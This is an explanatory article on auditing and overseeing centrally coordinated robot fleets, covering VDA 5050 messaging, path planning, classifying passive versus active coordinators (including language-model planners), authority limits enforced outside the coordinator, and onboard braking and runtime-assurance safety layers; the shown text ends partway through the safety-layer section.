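# Overseeing centrally coordinated robot fleets: auditing, human override and accountability

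## How one system runs many robots

A robot fleet is a group of robots that take commands or guidance from the same central system. Warehouses adopted such fleets early. In the summer of 2006 Kiva Systems, which Amazon later bought, opened its first permanent installation, where small wheeled robots slid under storage shelves, lifted them and carried them to workers who picked out the goods. *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses* (Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz, 2008) describes a large installation as one with 500 robots or more. By 2025 Amazon had hundreds of thousands of robots across its warehouses, according to *DeepFleet* (Amazon Robotics, 2025).

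A fleet's coordinator is the central software that directs its robots. It combines reports from the robots and other sensors into a shared picture, an estimate of where robots, people, objects and obstacles currently are. It uses this picture to decide what each robot should do next, sends the commands, and repeats the loop as the robots move and new reports come in. Each robot also has a local controller, software that runs a smaller, faster loop to move the machine and react to what is close by. Some coordinators only assign listed tasks by fixed rules, while others interpret the scene and choose the fleet's next steps themselves.

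### The parties

Take an invented warehouse with 200 mobile robots, one coordinator and four supervisors on shift. (All figures for this warehouse are illustrative.) Six kinds of people and organisations have a part in it:

- The robot maker builds the machines and usually writes their local controllers.
- The coordinator supplier writes the central software.
- The integrator makes the two work together on the site, which means drawing the routes, placing the charging points and connecting doors and lifts.
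- The fleet operator is the organisation that runs the fleet, here the warehouse company.
- Supervisors monitor the fleet, answer its requests and can intervene.
- Bystanders are all the other people within reach of a robot, such as an electrician on a visit. They have no screen and no way of seeing what the coordinator has planned.

One company can fill several of these roles. Amazon, for example, develops its own robots and runs the buildings they work in. Other sites have more layers than the list shows. The forum question *Fleet adapter vs vendor fleet manager in a real-world RMF deployment* describes a setup that already has a shared coordinator and an adapter that translates its commands for the robots, and asks whether to put a robot maker's own fleet manager in between. With that addition, two central programs may both affect where a robot goes.

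Technical standards do not settle who is responsible for what. The German car industry association VDA publishes VDA 5050, a widely used specification for the messages between coordinators and robots. The current version, *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), expressly leaves open how operators, integrators, vehicle manufacturers and suppliers of fleet control divide their duties. The specification is voluntary, and VDA warns against treating it as a safety standard.

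### One order, from arrival to detour

VDA 5050 is still the best public guide to what passes between a coordinator and its robots, and the illustrative warehouse follows it.

An order for a kettle arrives from the stock system. The coordinator has to choose a shelf that holds a kettle, a station where a worker can pick out the kettle, and a robot to carry the shelf there. Kiva chose the shelf and robot using a rule that combined distance with the number of needed products on each candidate shelf. In this example, the coordinator picks robot 62, which is empty and about 20 metres away, because a nearer robot is about to run low on charge.

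The coordinator then sends robot 62 its route to the shelf. The coordinator's map consists of points on the floor and the connections between them, and this route runs through twelve points, sent in two parts. The coordinator releases the first four points, which the robot may drive immediately. VDA calls this stretch the "base". The other eight points are the "horizon", which is planned but closed to the robot until the coordinator releases it. The robot must stop at the end of the base, but the coordinator normally extends the base before the robot gets there, so the robot does not have to brake. In this warehouse, the coordinator also keeps other robots out of any stretch it has released, so a release also serves as a reservation. VDA leaves such traffic rules to the supplier.

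Robot 62 sends status reports as it drives. VDA requires a report whenever something relevant happens, including when the robot passes a point, and at least every 30 seconds otherwise. If the points are two metres apart and the robot drives at 1.5 metres per second, it reports about every 1.3 seconds, and its last recorded point can be up to two metres behind it even before any network delay. With 150 of the 200 robots moving, the coordinator receives more than a hundred reports a second. Four people cannot read that many, so they see a map and a list of alerts. The map can use a separate stream of positions, which robots typically send once a second or faster, according to the software company FlowFuse (2026).

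Now a pallet falls across aisle 9. Robot 62's local controller stops it in front of the pallet, and the robot reports that it cannot reach its next point. Under VDA's rules, it must then wait for instructions and may not retry by itself. The coordinator marks the aisle as closed, cancels the robot's order and sends a new one that runs through aisle 11. For robots further back, it only has to replace the unreleased part of their routes. Kiva's software handled a similar case in a customer's warehouse, where an electrician had to drive a large lifting platform onto the floor. Staff blocked off an area, and the system routed the robots around it while the pickers kept filling orders.

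Robots with a released stretch inside aisle 9 are harder to redirect. Wireless messages can arrive late or not at all, so VDA does not allow a coordinator to alter a stretch after releasing it, and the coordinator must treat the stretch as already driven. It can send a command to cancel the order, but VDA describes that as unreliable too, for the same reason. Longer releases keep robots moving smoothly through short gaps in the network, but they also make the coordinator, or a supervisor working through it, wait longer to change the plan.

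Under the same rule, a robot that loses its network connection continues to its last released point. If the warehouse's whole network failed, each of the 200 robots would keep moving until it reached its own point and then stop, unless an obstacle or a safety function on the robot stopped it earlier.

### What runs where, and how fast

In VDA's scheme, the coordinator assigns orders, manages traffic and charging, resolves deadlocks (when robots block one another and none can move), and operates doors and lifts. Each robot works out its position, drives the route, carries out actions such as lifting, and reports its status. Some robots follow a path that the coordinator or an engineer has defined, while others plan their own path between points.

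A humanoid robot needs more layers, because it has to keep its balance and use its hands. The London company Humanoid introduced a four-layer system in February 2026, according to The Robot Report's *KinetIQ framework from Humanoid orchestrates robot fleets* (2026). The speeds given here are from the company's own description, *KinetIQ*. The fleet layer assigns work over seconds, minutes or longer. A layer for each robot breaks its task into steps over seconds to minutes. Below that, a neural network turns an instruction such as "lift the tote" into target positions for the hands and body ten times a second. A body controller moves the robot toward those positions, updating fifty times a second, and a further control loop absorbs impacts a thousand times a second.

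The work is divided this way mainly because slow decisions can be sent over a network and fast ones mostly cannot. But the boundary is not always clear. Humanoid runs its ten-times-a-second neural network partly on the robot and partly in the cloud, and has had to train it to cope with the delay. At Kiva, each robot had its own software agent to plan its path, but Wurman and colleagues describe the agents as a computation that can be spread across servers. Software that serves a single robot does not necessarily run on that robot, so predicting the effects of a network failure requires knowing where the software runs.

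### Why one robot's route depends on the others

Finding the shortest route for one robot is easy. Kiva used a standard textbook method for it. The difficulty starts when routes meet.

Researchers call the general problem multi-agent path-finding. *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2019) describes the basic version, in which time runs in equal steps and at each step a robot either moves to a neighbouring point or waits. Most versions forbid two robots to be at the same point at the same time, and many also forbid them to swap places in one step, since they would have to drive through each other.

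Suppose an aisle is one robot wide and four points long, with open floor at both ends where robots can pass. Robot A must cross from the open floor at the west end to the open floor at the east end, and robot B must cross the other way. Alone, either would need five steps, four to reach the last point in the aisle and one to leave it. If both set off at the same time, they meet in the middle after two steps.

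If A waits for one step, A and B arrive at the same point in step three. With two waits they meet head-on again, nearer the west end, and with three they collide at the first point of the aisle. A must wait for four steps to enter as B leaves. B then arrives after five steps and A after nine. *Pairwise Symmetry Reasoning for Multi-Agent Path Finding Search* (2021) explains why such corridors are also hard for planning software. A program that repairs one collision at a time tries one short wait after another, and each repair produces the next collision. In one small example from the paper, the search ended in sixteen branches, two of which held a best plan.

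With two robots, it makes no difference which one waits. The order matters once a third robot, C, follows one step behind A, also going east. If B goes first, the arrival times are 5, 9 and 10 steps, a total of 24. If A and C go first, they are 5, 6 and 10, a total of 21. So B should now wait, although its task and route haven't changed. A supervisor who looked only at B would see it idle in front of an empty aisle.

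The example also shows that "best" needs a definition. The last robot arrives after ten steps under either plan, so the plans tie if the coordinator minimises the time the whole group takes to finish, but not if it minimises the sum of the robots' individual times. Stern and colleagues describe both measures as standard, and the choice between them determines which robots, and which customers' orders, have to wait.

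Finding the best joint plan becomes very hard as fleets grow. Most of the nine problem variants in *A Hyper-Logical View on Multi-Agent Path Planning* (2026) are NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case in a manageable time as the problem grows. At real sites, new tasks also arrive all day, robots run late, and people take varying amounts of time. For reasons like these, Wurman and colleagues gave up on a single optimal allocation of robots, shelves and stations and used quick rules of thumb instead. They also expected any optimised solution to be fragile.

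Large numbers of robots also cause unplanned traffic problems, such as jams and deadlocks. *DeepFleet* describes an attempt to predict them from records of Amazon's robots. Amazon Robotics tested how well four models could forecast the next 60 seconds, using a week of data from seven warehouse floors that it had kept out of the training. Errors in estimating how much time robots lose by getting in each other's way ranged from 3.4 percent for the best model to 187 percent for the worst. The test covered only forecasting, so it does not show that a model could safely direct the floor.

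### Central, decentralised and mixed coordination

The robots in the aisle could also have coordinated without a central computer, for instance by following a rule that the robot that arrives second backs off. In this decentralised coordination, each robot decides using its own sensors and messages exchanged with its neighbours. However, a robot that sees only its neighbourhood may miss that A and C together should go before B.

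Jamshidpey, Wahby and colleagues (2025) compared five designs for covering an area with 4, 8 or 16 ground robots, ranging from random wandering to a course fixed in advance. Most designs also used drones as supervisors or beacons. The more centralised designs were much faster and covered the area more completely and evenly. When the researchers made up to three quarters of the ground robots fail, the decentralised designs lost less performance, but they only matched the centralised ones.

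That is a good result for central control, but the researchers left a large gap by deferring the question of supervisor failure to future work. The Kiva article has the same gap. It claims that the system has "no single point of failure" because one broken robot does not stop the floor, but a broken coordinator might. Central coordination produces better joint plans but makes the fleet dependent on one system and its network, and an error in the shared picture can misdirect every robot that relies on it.

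Most working fleets mix the two approaches, and VDA 5050 allows the mix to vary across one floor. A robot may plan its own path in open areas, but in specially marked zones it must submit its path and wait for the coordinator to approve it.

### Warehouses, humanoids, drones and robotaxis

Warehouse robots are closest to fully central control. Miller's *Benefits of Centralized Mobile Robot Control* describes an extreme case, 634AI's Maestro system. Cameras cover the whole floor and one controller issues the commands, so the robots can be simpler and cheaper. Miller compares the system to an airport control tower, but this understates how much the robots depend on the controller, since a pilot can still fly the aircraft after losing contact with the tower.

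Humanoid fleets are centrally coordinated in a narrower sense. KinetIQ's fleet layer decides which robot does which job and in what order, while lower layers handle paths and grasps. This account is based entirely on the company's description of its own product.

Drone swarms vary in how centrally they are controlled. In a light show, the drones usually fly paths that a computer on the ground planned beforehand. In other swarms, each drone adjusts to its neighbours, and no central system holds a plan for the whole group.

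Each robotaxi detects the traffic around it and decides for itself when to brake, turn or change lanes. A centre dispatches cars to passengers, and people there can advise a car that meets a situation it cannot resolve. But the centre does not plan the cars' movements jointly, as a warehouse coordinator does for its robots. Robotaxis are therefore only a partial case of central coordination, though they are useful evidence about how a few people can supervise many machines from a distance.

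## Finding out what the coordinator decides

Two warehouses with identical robots can leave very different decisions to their central software. A passive task scheduler assigns listed tasks by fixed rules, using data from people or other systems. It doesn't interpret the scene or set its own subgoals. An active coordinator estimates the state of the site from sensor data, chooses actions and has the robots carry them out without a person approving each one.

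Passive schedulers and active coordinators both send commands automatically, so a fleet that moves without anyone pressing a button may still have a passive scheduler. The coordinator that sent robot 62 to fetch a kettle was close to a passive scheduler. The stock system supplied the order, an engineer had drawn the routes, and a fixed rule picked the shelf and the robot. Anyone with the same rules and data could have predicted the result. An active coordinator's results are much harder to predict because they also depend on how the software interprets, say, a camera image.

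### Five questions for an assessor

A product description may not show which kind of coordinator a site has. An assessor can find out by asking five yes-or-no questions, and each "yes" adds to what the audit covers. The assessor should also ask for logs and a demonstration to back up the answers.

An auditor should establish whether the system interprets sensor data. A robot that reports its last point supplies a fact the coordinator can use directly. A camera supplies pixels, and software has to work out whether a dark patch is oil, a shadow or a tyre mark. The audit then has to cover what the software misses, what it detects by mistake and how old its information is. In *Multi-Robot Planning and Control from CCTV Camera Networks in a Real Warehouse*, Robinson, Ramtoula and colleagues (2026) removed the sensors from four robots and steered them with 30 fixed cameras and one server. Their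 software marked out the driveable floor in each camera view once, at installation. The planner steers robots around one another, but a spill that appeared later would still count as driveable floor unless something updated the map. Only robots were present in the test area, so the trial provides little evidence of how the system handles unexpected hazards. The auditor should therefore ask what the software is designed to detect, as well as how accurately it does so.

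The auditor next needs to establish whether the system chooses actions that nobody listed. A passive scheduler takes its tasks from a list and its routes from a drawn map, and an auditor can read both. Robinson and colleagues' planner builds each path from six basic motions (three forward arcs, two turns on the spot and a wait), and nobody wrote down the resulting paths beforehand. Other systems create new tasks, such as inspecting a patch of floor. Nobody can check an open-ended set of actions one by one, so the auditor has to examine the limits that apply to all of them and the software that rejects bad proposals.

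The auditor should find out whether the coordinator acts without a person's approval. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) describes Amazon's Eluna as a system that helps operators make better-informed decisions. If the operators then act on its advice themselves, Eluna is an adviser and neither definition fits. The auditor should then check whether the operators have enough time and information to disagree with it. Where the software acts by itself, the auditor needs to know how quickly a command takes effect and how long a person has to stop it. The same coordinator may need approval for some decisions and not others. For example, it might close an aisle on its own but need approval to send a robot into a walkway. Approving a whole plan also provides less oversight than it seems to, because a supervisor who presses "start" at six in the morning hasn't reviewed what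 the coordinator will do at noon.

Some systems change their plans or subgoals as they run. A coordinator that sends a robot around a closed aisle changes only its route, but one that drops a delivery so the robot can inspect something changes its task, at least for a few minutes. Tests of single decisions can miss problems that build up over a series of such changes. The auditor needs to know which events trigger a new plan and what happens to the tasks it displaces. Davey's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in $12bln Europe push* quotes an Amazon vice president on the next version of the company's Proteus robot, which workers will be able to instruct in ordinary language: "It figures out the priority, the route, the timing." Setting the priority means deciding which jobs wait. It isn't clear from the quotation whether the robot or a central system would do that, so an assessor would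 have to ask.

Finally, the auditor needs to know whether the system learns from operation, because if it does, a test from March may not describe its behaviour in June. A supplier may retrain a model and install it as a new version, which the operator can test first. When software adjusts itself on site, the operator can't test each change in advance, so it needs limits on what the software may adjust and checks that run all the time. In both cases the auditor has to know which version made which decision.

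A coordinator is active if it interprets sensor data, chooses its actions and has them carried out without waiting for a person to release them. By this test, Robinson and colleagues built an active coordinator, even though an operator picks every robot's destination. An assessor can use the answers about replanning and learning to judge how far the system's later behaviour may differ from what they saw.

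### A spill in aisle 14

Suppose a bottle of cooking oil breaks in aisle 14 of the example warehouse. The robots' scanners detect objects that stand up from the floor, so the robots don't stop for a thin film of oil. Three robots are in the aisle, and 17 others are routed through it.

With a passive scheduler, nothing changes until a person notices the oil. After four minutes, a picker sees oily wheel tracks and calls the supervisors, one of whom closes the aisle on the screen. The scheduler then applies its routing rule and reroutes the robots that have not yet reached the aisle. A cleaner mops the floor, and the supervisor checks it and reopens the aisle.

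With an active coordinator, an overhead camera records a dark patch within seconds and an image model labels it as liquid. The coordinator closes the aisle, reroutes the 17 robots and diverts another robot from a delivery to take a closer picture. If that picture confirms the spill, the coordinator sends a cleaning machine and adds an alert to the supervisors' list. Later it compares a new image with an old one, classifies the floor as dry and reopens the aisle. The three robots already in the aisle are a problem under either system, because VDA 5050 does not let a coordinator alter a stretch it has already released.

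Researchers are working on parts of such a system. *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) proposes software that turns camera images into hazard assessments and automated responses. *Multi-Agent Robotic Control with Onboard Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a planned simulation similar to the spill example. An image model first writes a free-text description of something unusual on the floor, and a second query assigns the description to a fixed category. The resulting task goes into a high-priority queue, and the central program interrupts the robot's current job to have it move the object. Because this is only a plan, it shows how designers divide up the decisions but not how well the software makes them.

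The assessor can now list every decision in the event and who or what makes it:

| Decision | Passive scheduler | Active coordinator | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there something on the floor? | Picker | Camera and image model | Missed spills, false alarms, places without a camera |
| Is it dangerous? | Picker and supervisor | Image model, with a preset threshold | Who set the threshold, and from what tests |
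| How much floor should close? | Supervisor | Coordinator | Whether a closure can trap robots or block a station |
| What happens to robots already in the aisle? | They finish their released stretch unless someone stops them | The same | Length of released stretches |
| Which way do the other robots go? | Scheduler, by a fixed rule | Coordinator | Congestion in nearby aisles |
| Should a robot leave its task to inspect? | Does not arise | Coordinator | Which tasks it may interrupt |
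| Which orders wait? | Scheduler, by order priority | Coordinator | What it optimises, and for whom |
| Who hears about it? | The picker calls the supervisors | Coordinator, by an alert rule | Events that produce no alert |
| When does the aisle reopen? | Supervisor, after looking | Coordinator, from an image | Evidence it needs before reopening |

The passive scheduler makes two of these decisions, and the active coordinator makes or shares in almost all of them. They also tend to fail differently. Robots under the passive scheduler may keep driving through oil until someone notices it. With the active coordinator, the aisle may be closed within seconds, but one wrong label can reopen it and send every waiting robot into the oil.

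People also make some of the active coordinator's decisions in advance. Suppose its cameras check 40 aisles once a minute, or 57,600 checks a day. If one check in 10,000 produces a false alarm, the coordinator needlessly closes an aisle about six times a day. With a stricter threshold, it would make fewer false closures but miss more real spills. An engineer chose the threshold, possibly years before the bottle broke and without visiting the site. The inventory should name this person or team alongside the people on shift.

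### KinetIQ, where no single layer closes the loop

Humanoid's KinetIQ is harder to classify than either warehouse system because it divides the work among four layers, numbered from the bottom. System 0 controls the body, System 1 is a neural network that sets target positions, System 2 directs one robot and System 3 manages the fleet. The lower two update many times a second, while the upper two work over seconds or minutes. Each layer receives goals from the one above and uses the one below as a set of tools. For example, System 2 can call on navigation, grasping or a perception query, and it revises its short plans as the results come in.

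System 3 organises the fleet's work into workflows. A workflow records which operations are possible, what each depends on and which robots or people can carry it out. Humanoid compares its workflows to Petri nets, a standard way of drawing processes in which tokens move between places. In a simple case, a token stands for a tote. The step from "on the shelf" to "at the station", called a transition, can happen only if a robot is free and the station is empty.

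In a fixed workflow, the designer decides which transitions are open. System 3 opens and closes them during the work, for instance when a robot fails, a task takes too long or a person intervenes. It can also move a job to another robot without restarting anything. Humanoid presents this as a way to start a site with simple task definitions and refine them later. Because System 3 can change the workflow approved on opening day, an auditor also needs the rules that govern those changes and a log of the changes made.

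The company says System 3 works with assignments, dependencies and progress, and does not reason directly about perception. Judged alone, it would not meet the criterion of interpreting sensor data and might be classed as a scheduler with unusually flexible lists.

When a robot tries to pick up a bottle, System 1 continuously estimates how many steps remain until the task succeeds. The estimate normally falls toward zero. If it stops falling, System 2 can retry, change its approach or pass the problem up to System 3, which can give the job to another robot. A neural network's interpretation of camera images can therefore change an assignment at fleet level, even though the fleet layer never processes an image.

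The assessor therefore has to apply the five questions to the whole loop, from the sensors to the robots' movements, and by that standard KinetIQ is an active coordinator. This matters when different companies supply the layers, because the fleet layer's supplier could truthfully say that its product doesn't interpret images, while the robot supplier could deny assigning work. Humanoid also expects the boundaries between its layers to blur, so an audit organised around the current layers may not fit a later version.

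Whether the coordinator learns from experience is the least certain point. Humanoid describes a design in which System 3 gradually uses records of past work, including human interventions, to change how it represents and schedules tasks. The company also concedes that much of its vision remains unrealised. An assessor would have to find out what a particular installation does now and whether a software update could turn on learning.

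### DeepFleet, where a forecast may steer the fleet

Amazon has published a good deal about how its DeepFleet models work, but much less about what they do in working warehouses.

*DeepFleet* represents a warehouse floor as a network of locations and permitted moves. The data include each robot's location, heading and goal, and whether it is carrying a load. Each model receives recent history and predicts what comes next. Most of the models predict actions, such as driving forward, turning, loading or waiting. Each prediction becomes the starting point for the next until the model has covered 60 seconds, so an early mistake can affect everything after it.

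The four models differ mainly in how much of the floor they use and how they represent it. The test on a week of data from seven floors gave these results:

| Model | What it uses | Parameters | Position error | Congestion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | One robot and its nearest robots, locations and objects | 97 million | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
| Robot-floor | Each robot's history and the whole floor | 840 million | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
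| Image-floor | The floor as a grid of pixels | 900 million | 25.0 m | 187% |
| Graph-floor | The floor as connected points | 13 million | 10.8 m | 14.2% |

The position error is the average distance between the predicted and actual paths, after stretching or compressing time to match the two as closely as possible. A forecast that puts a robot on the right path but several seconds late can therefore still score well. The congestion error is based on the share of travel time that robots lose by getting in one another's way. It is the difference between the forecast and actual shares, divided by the actual share. If trips take 100 seconds in total but would take 80 on an empty floor, the actual share is 20 percent.

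No model was best at everything. The robot-floor model predicted the timing of loading and unloading most accurately. The models differed in size and in the amount of training data, so the test does not clearly show which design is best. In the illustrative warehouse, where points are two metres apart, even the smallest position error among the models would put a robot more than four points from its true position. Such predictions are too imprecise for reserving a particular point for a robot, but they may be good enough to warn of a jam.

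Amazon announced that DeepFleet would coordinate the movement of robots across its network and improve the fleet's travel time by 10 percent. The announcement gives no baseline, list of sites or method of measurement. Amazon Science's post *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* gives the 10 percent as an improvement in the "efficiency" of robot deployments. It says that DeepFleet can already help assign tasks and route robots around congestion, but ends by describing congestion prediction as the initial use and task assignment as a longer-term goal. The *DeepFleet* paper refers to applications still under development.

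These statements may all be true of different sites, dates or versions, but an auditor cannot tell from them whether DeepFleet is currently deciding anything. A good forecast does not prove the 10 percent gain, and even if the gain is real, the auditor still would not know which decisions produced it.

Supervisors may see a congestion forecast on a screen and decide whether to act, a route planner may treat a predicted jam as extra travel time, or software may use the forecast to choose which robot gets which task. Amazon Science's earlier post *Predicting congestion in fleets of robots* describes a planner that found each robot's path separately and ignored interactions between robots. The researchers wanted congestion forecasts to help it plan better for the whole fleet. A forecasting model used this way can change where a robot goes without commanding it directly.

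Suppose a robot needs 60 seconds to get through aisle 9 and 66 seconds to get through aisle 11, and traffic will add 4 seconds in aisle 9. Aisle 9 is still faster, at 64 seconds. The planner will pick it if the forecast overstates the delay by 3.4 percent, but if the forecast overstates it by 187 percent, the predicted delay is about 11.5 seconds and the planner will pick aisle 11. (Amazon measured these errors for whole floors, so applying them to one aisle is only an illustration.) If the same forecast reaches 30 robots at once, they may all turn into aisle 11 and create a jam there.

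The auditor should ask for a list of every live program that receives the model's forecasts, and what each program does if they are late or missing. The operator can also replay an hour of recorded work twice, once with the forecasts and once without, and count the decisions that differ. If none do, the model does not currently affect decisions. If a tenth of all routes change, the model belongs in the decision inventory, regardless of its name or original purpose.

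### Coordinators built on language models

A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, can also coordinate robots. *Multi-Robot Task Planning for Multi-Object Retrieval Tasks with Distributed On-Site Knowledge* (2025) divides existing designs into those in which robots negotiate a plan with one another in ordinary language and those in which one central model splits up the task and assigns the parts.

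Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation*, built a central coordinator for a simulated city in which fire spreads and robots must escort people to safety. It works in a loop:

1. Software combines the robots' observations into a map and notes when a robot last observed each region.
2. The language model receives a written summary of the map, the robots and the unfinished tasks. It writes out its reasoning, assigns some drones to a separate search program and creates subtasks for the other robots, such as escorting a group or searching a street. It also states which subtasks must come first.
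3. A validator checks that every subtask uses a known action and a real region, and that no subtasks are waiting for each other in a circle. It sends faulty plans back with a reason, up to a fixed number of times.
4. A conventional optimiser assigns the subtasks to ground robots so that the total time is as short as possible.
5. A failed task, a relevant change on the map or the completion of the current subtasks starts the loop again.

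In simulation, the system rescued 98 percent of the people, compared with 89 percent for the best earlier method tested. These figures come from five runs per method.

The term "language-model coordinator" describes this system only loosely. The language model decides what needs doing, the optimiser assigns each task to a ground robot, and the search program chooses where its drones fly without input from the language model. An inventory has to list these parts separately because each can make a different kind of mistake.

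One experiment shows why the validator isn't enough. Mendoza and colleagues rebuilt some mechanisms of an earlier system, CoMuRoS, in their own simulation, and that version rescued only 32.5 percent of the people. The language model repeatedly concluded in its written reasoning that it could stop exploring because robots had observed every region once, although new groups kept appearing. Checking each proposed subtask cannot catch this error, since every listed subtask may be valid while the necessary one is missing. The model kept exploring when it was given the age of its observations. An auditor should therefore check what the summary leaves out as well as what the model does with it.

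Errors in the map can also be hard to detect. When a drone in the simulation flies over people and misses them, it reports the region as clear. The search program then gives the region less weight, so drones return there less often and have fewer chances to correct the mistake. In one run, the language model cancelled an escort after robots reported the pick-up region as empty, and ordered a search nearby. This was sensible if the people had moved, but if the robots had missed them, the model would have cancelled the escort for people who were still there.

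*LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (Borate, Rai B and colleagues, 2025) describes the original CoMuRoS, which ran on real robots. A central language model allocates tasks, and each robot has its own language model that writes code to carry them out. In one experiment, the researchers knocked an object off a four-legged robot in the middle of a delivery. The central model had a second robot pick up the object and had the first robot sit, because the second robot's arm could not reach the four-legged robot while it was standing. This recovery worked in nine of ten trials, and the other failed because the new plan put the steps in the wrong order. Mendoza and colleagues' version left out several of the original's features, so its low score does not show how well CoMuRoS works as designed.

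CoMuRoS adds two easily overlooked entries to the inventory. Each robot classifies what it detects as relevant or irrelevant to the team's tasks, and reports only relevant events to the central model. In the experiments, a robot correctly ignored an object thrown in front of it. In aisle 14, though, a robot with a delivery to make might class a wet floor as irrelevant and never report the spill to the coordinator. The central model also assigns work to people. When a ball fell outside its box and no robot could retrieve it, the model gave the job to the user, and this worked in all five trials. A warehouse operator would want to know whether its coordinator could send a person into an aisle where robots are still moving.

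The choice of language model is part of the configuration to audit. When Mendoza and colleagues replaced their model with two others and changed nothing else, the average rescue rate was 97 percent with one and 92 percent with the other. Borate and colleagues ran their model at a setting that adds some randomness to its answers. The same situation can therefore produce different plans, so one successful demonstration is weak evidence for such a system.

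### Is the difference only one of degree?

The two kinds of coordinator are not always easy to tell apart. When robot 62 reported that it could not reach its next point, the coordinator marked all of aisle 9 as closed. Inferring a blocked aisle from one stopped robot is a small act of interpretation, even if a fixed rule produced it. Robinson and colleagues' system constantly interprets camera images but leaves a person to choose every destination. The five questions let assessors describe such borderline cases, though they do not remove them. Two assessors who disagree about whether to call a system active can still agree that it closes aisles by itself and never creates a task.

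The more serious part of the objection is that a plain optimiser can also cause harm, even without a camera. Suppose a passive scheduler brings a picker a new shelf every eight seconds, or 450 an hour. If a manager changes the interval to seven seconds, the picker has to handle about 514 an hour. The faster pace may hurt the picker's wrists, even though the software has followed its rules.

*Long-Term Employment Outlook for Amazon Employees in the Robot Era*, published by Business News This Week, reports on a 2025 study of Amazon warehouses covering 2016 to 2019, years before the company announced DeepFleet. Sites with robots had 40 percent fewer severe injuries than other sites but 77 percent more non-severe ones, and the researchers suggested that a faster pace of work might explain the increase. The study compared whole sites, so it can't separate the effect of the scheduling software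 from the effects of the robots or the targets that managers set. Even so, the findings make it hard to argue that a passive scheduler needs no oversight.

The amount of oversight a system gets should depend on what its decisions can do to people, not on whether it is labelled a passive scheduler or an active coordinator. A scheduler that sets the pace for a hundred pickers may need more attention than an active coordinator that drives four robots through empty aisles. The distinction is still useful for deciding where to look. With a passive scheduler, most causes of harm lie in its targets, its rules and the data it receives, and an auditor can examine all of these before the shift begins. An active coordinator has targets and rules too, but it also acts on its own estimate of the site, so some of its mistakes will appear only while the robots are moving.

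## Setting limits the coordinator cannot change

Because tests can't catch every mistake, the fleet operator has to decide in advance which mistakes an active coordinator must be unable to act on. Something other than the coordinator has to enforce those limits, because a limit set only in the coordinator's software can fail when that software does.

### Who may order what

The operator can go through the decision inventory and sort the commands into three groups: those the coordinator may give alone, those that need a person's approval, and those it can never give. In the example warehouse, the result might look like this:

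| Command | Coordinator's authority | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a robot, route or charging time | Acts alone | No special limit |
| Lower a robot's speed | Acts alone | No special limit |
| Close up to three aisles | Acts alone | Separate software counts the closures |
| Close a fourth aisle | Needs approval | Separate software holds the command |
| Reopen an aisle after a spill | Needs approval | Separate software holds the command |
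| Send a robot across a pickers' walkway | Needs approval | Separate software, plus a speed cap on the robot |
| Drive faster than the robot's speed cap | Never | Safety controller on the robot |
| Shrink the area that the scanner watches for people | Never | Safety controller on the robot |
| Restart a robot after someone presses its emergency stop | Never | Reset switch on the robot |

Most of the table follows the rule of thumb that the coordinator may tighten a restriction by itself but needs a person to loosen one. Closing an aisle because of a shadow delays some orders, while reopening one that is still oily makes robots slide. The rule has exceptions. For example, the fourth closure needs approval, because a coordinator that closed every aisle at once could trap a picker behind a row of stationary robots.

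The operator also has to decide what happens when nobody answers a request for approval. Here the aisle stays closed and the robots wait. If the software treated an unanswered request as approved, the coordinator would act alone whenever the supervisors were busy.

Supervisors must also be unable to send commands in the "never" group from their screens. Those screens work through the coordinator, so a faulty coordinator could send any command that a supervisor can send from them. In this warehouse, the robots reject any network message that raises the speed cap. To raise the cap, an engineer has to redo the risk assessment and connect a service tool to each robot.

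### Why the robot needs its own brakes

Suppose a robot drives at 2 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. Its stopping distance has two parts. It first travels at full speed until the brakes act, and then it slows down:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

The robot needs 2 metres to brake. If its own scanner detects an obstacle and an onboard controller reacts within 0.05 seconds, the delay adds 0.1 metres, for a total of 2.1 metres. If the stop command has to come over the network and takes 0.3 seconds, the delay adds 0.6 metres, for a total of 2.6 metres. A robot that waits for the network command would therefore hit a person standing 2.3 metres ahead, while one using the onboard controller would stop in time.

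| Speed | Delay | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 0.05 s | 2.1 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.3 s | 2.6 m |
| 2 m/s | 2 s | 6.0 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.05 s | 0.55 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.3 s | 0.8 m |

Local braking matters most when the network is slow or fails. The first two rows show only a modest benefit because 0.3 seconds is the delay when the network is working well. In that case, halving the speed saves 1.8 metres even with the slower reaction, more than three times as much as moving the reaction on board. But if a message takes two seconds, the robot needs 6 metres to stop, and if the message never arrives, no distance is enough. An engineer can measure and guarantee the worst-case delay inside one robot, which is much harder to do for a wireless network shared by 200.

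A picker walking toward the robot at 1.5 metres per second covers another 3.1 metres in the 2.05 seconds the robot takes to stop, so the robot would have to start braking when they are about 5.2 metres apart. If the robot were travelling at 1 metre per second, that distance would fall to about 2.1 metres, which is one reason to slow robots down wherever people walk.

### How a safety layer takes over

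A safety layer is a set of functions that limit or stop motion and don't depend on the coordinator working correctly. Engineers often build it by a method called runtime assurance. A complex controller drives the machine, although nobody can prove it will always behave well. A simple monitor watches that controller, and a simple backup controller takes over when the machine reaches a boundary. Engineers then have to thoroughly verify only the two simple parts.

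On a warehouse robot, the method could work like this:

1. The coordinator sends a route, and the robot's planning software turns it into a speed and a direction.
2. The monitor measures the wheel speed and the distance to the nearest object, using sensors on the robot.
3. It calculates whether the backup could still stop the robot in time if the current command ran until the next check.
4. If so, it lets the command through unchanged.
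5. If not, it cuts off the planning software and the backup applies the brakes.
6. The planning software gets control back only after a fixed condition holds, such as two seconds with a clear path. Without such a condition, the two controllers could keep taking over from each other.

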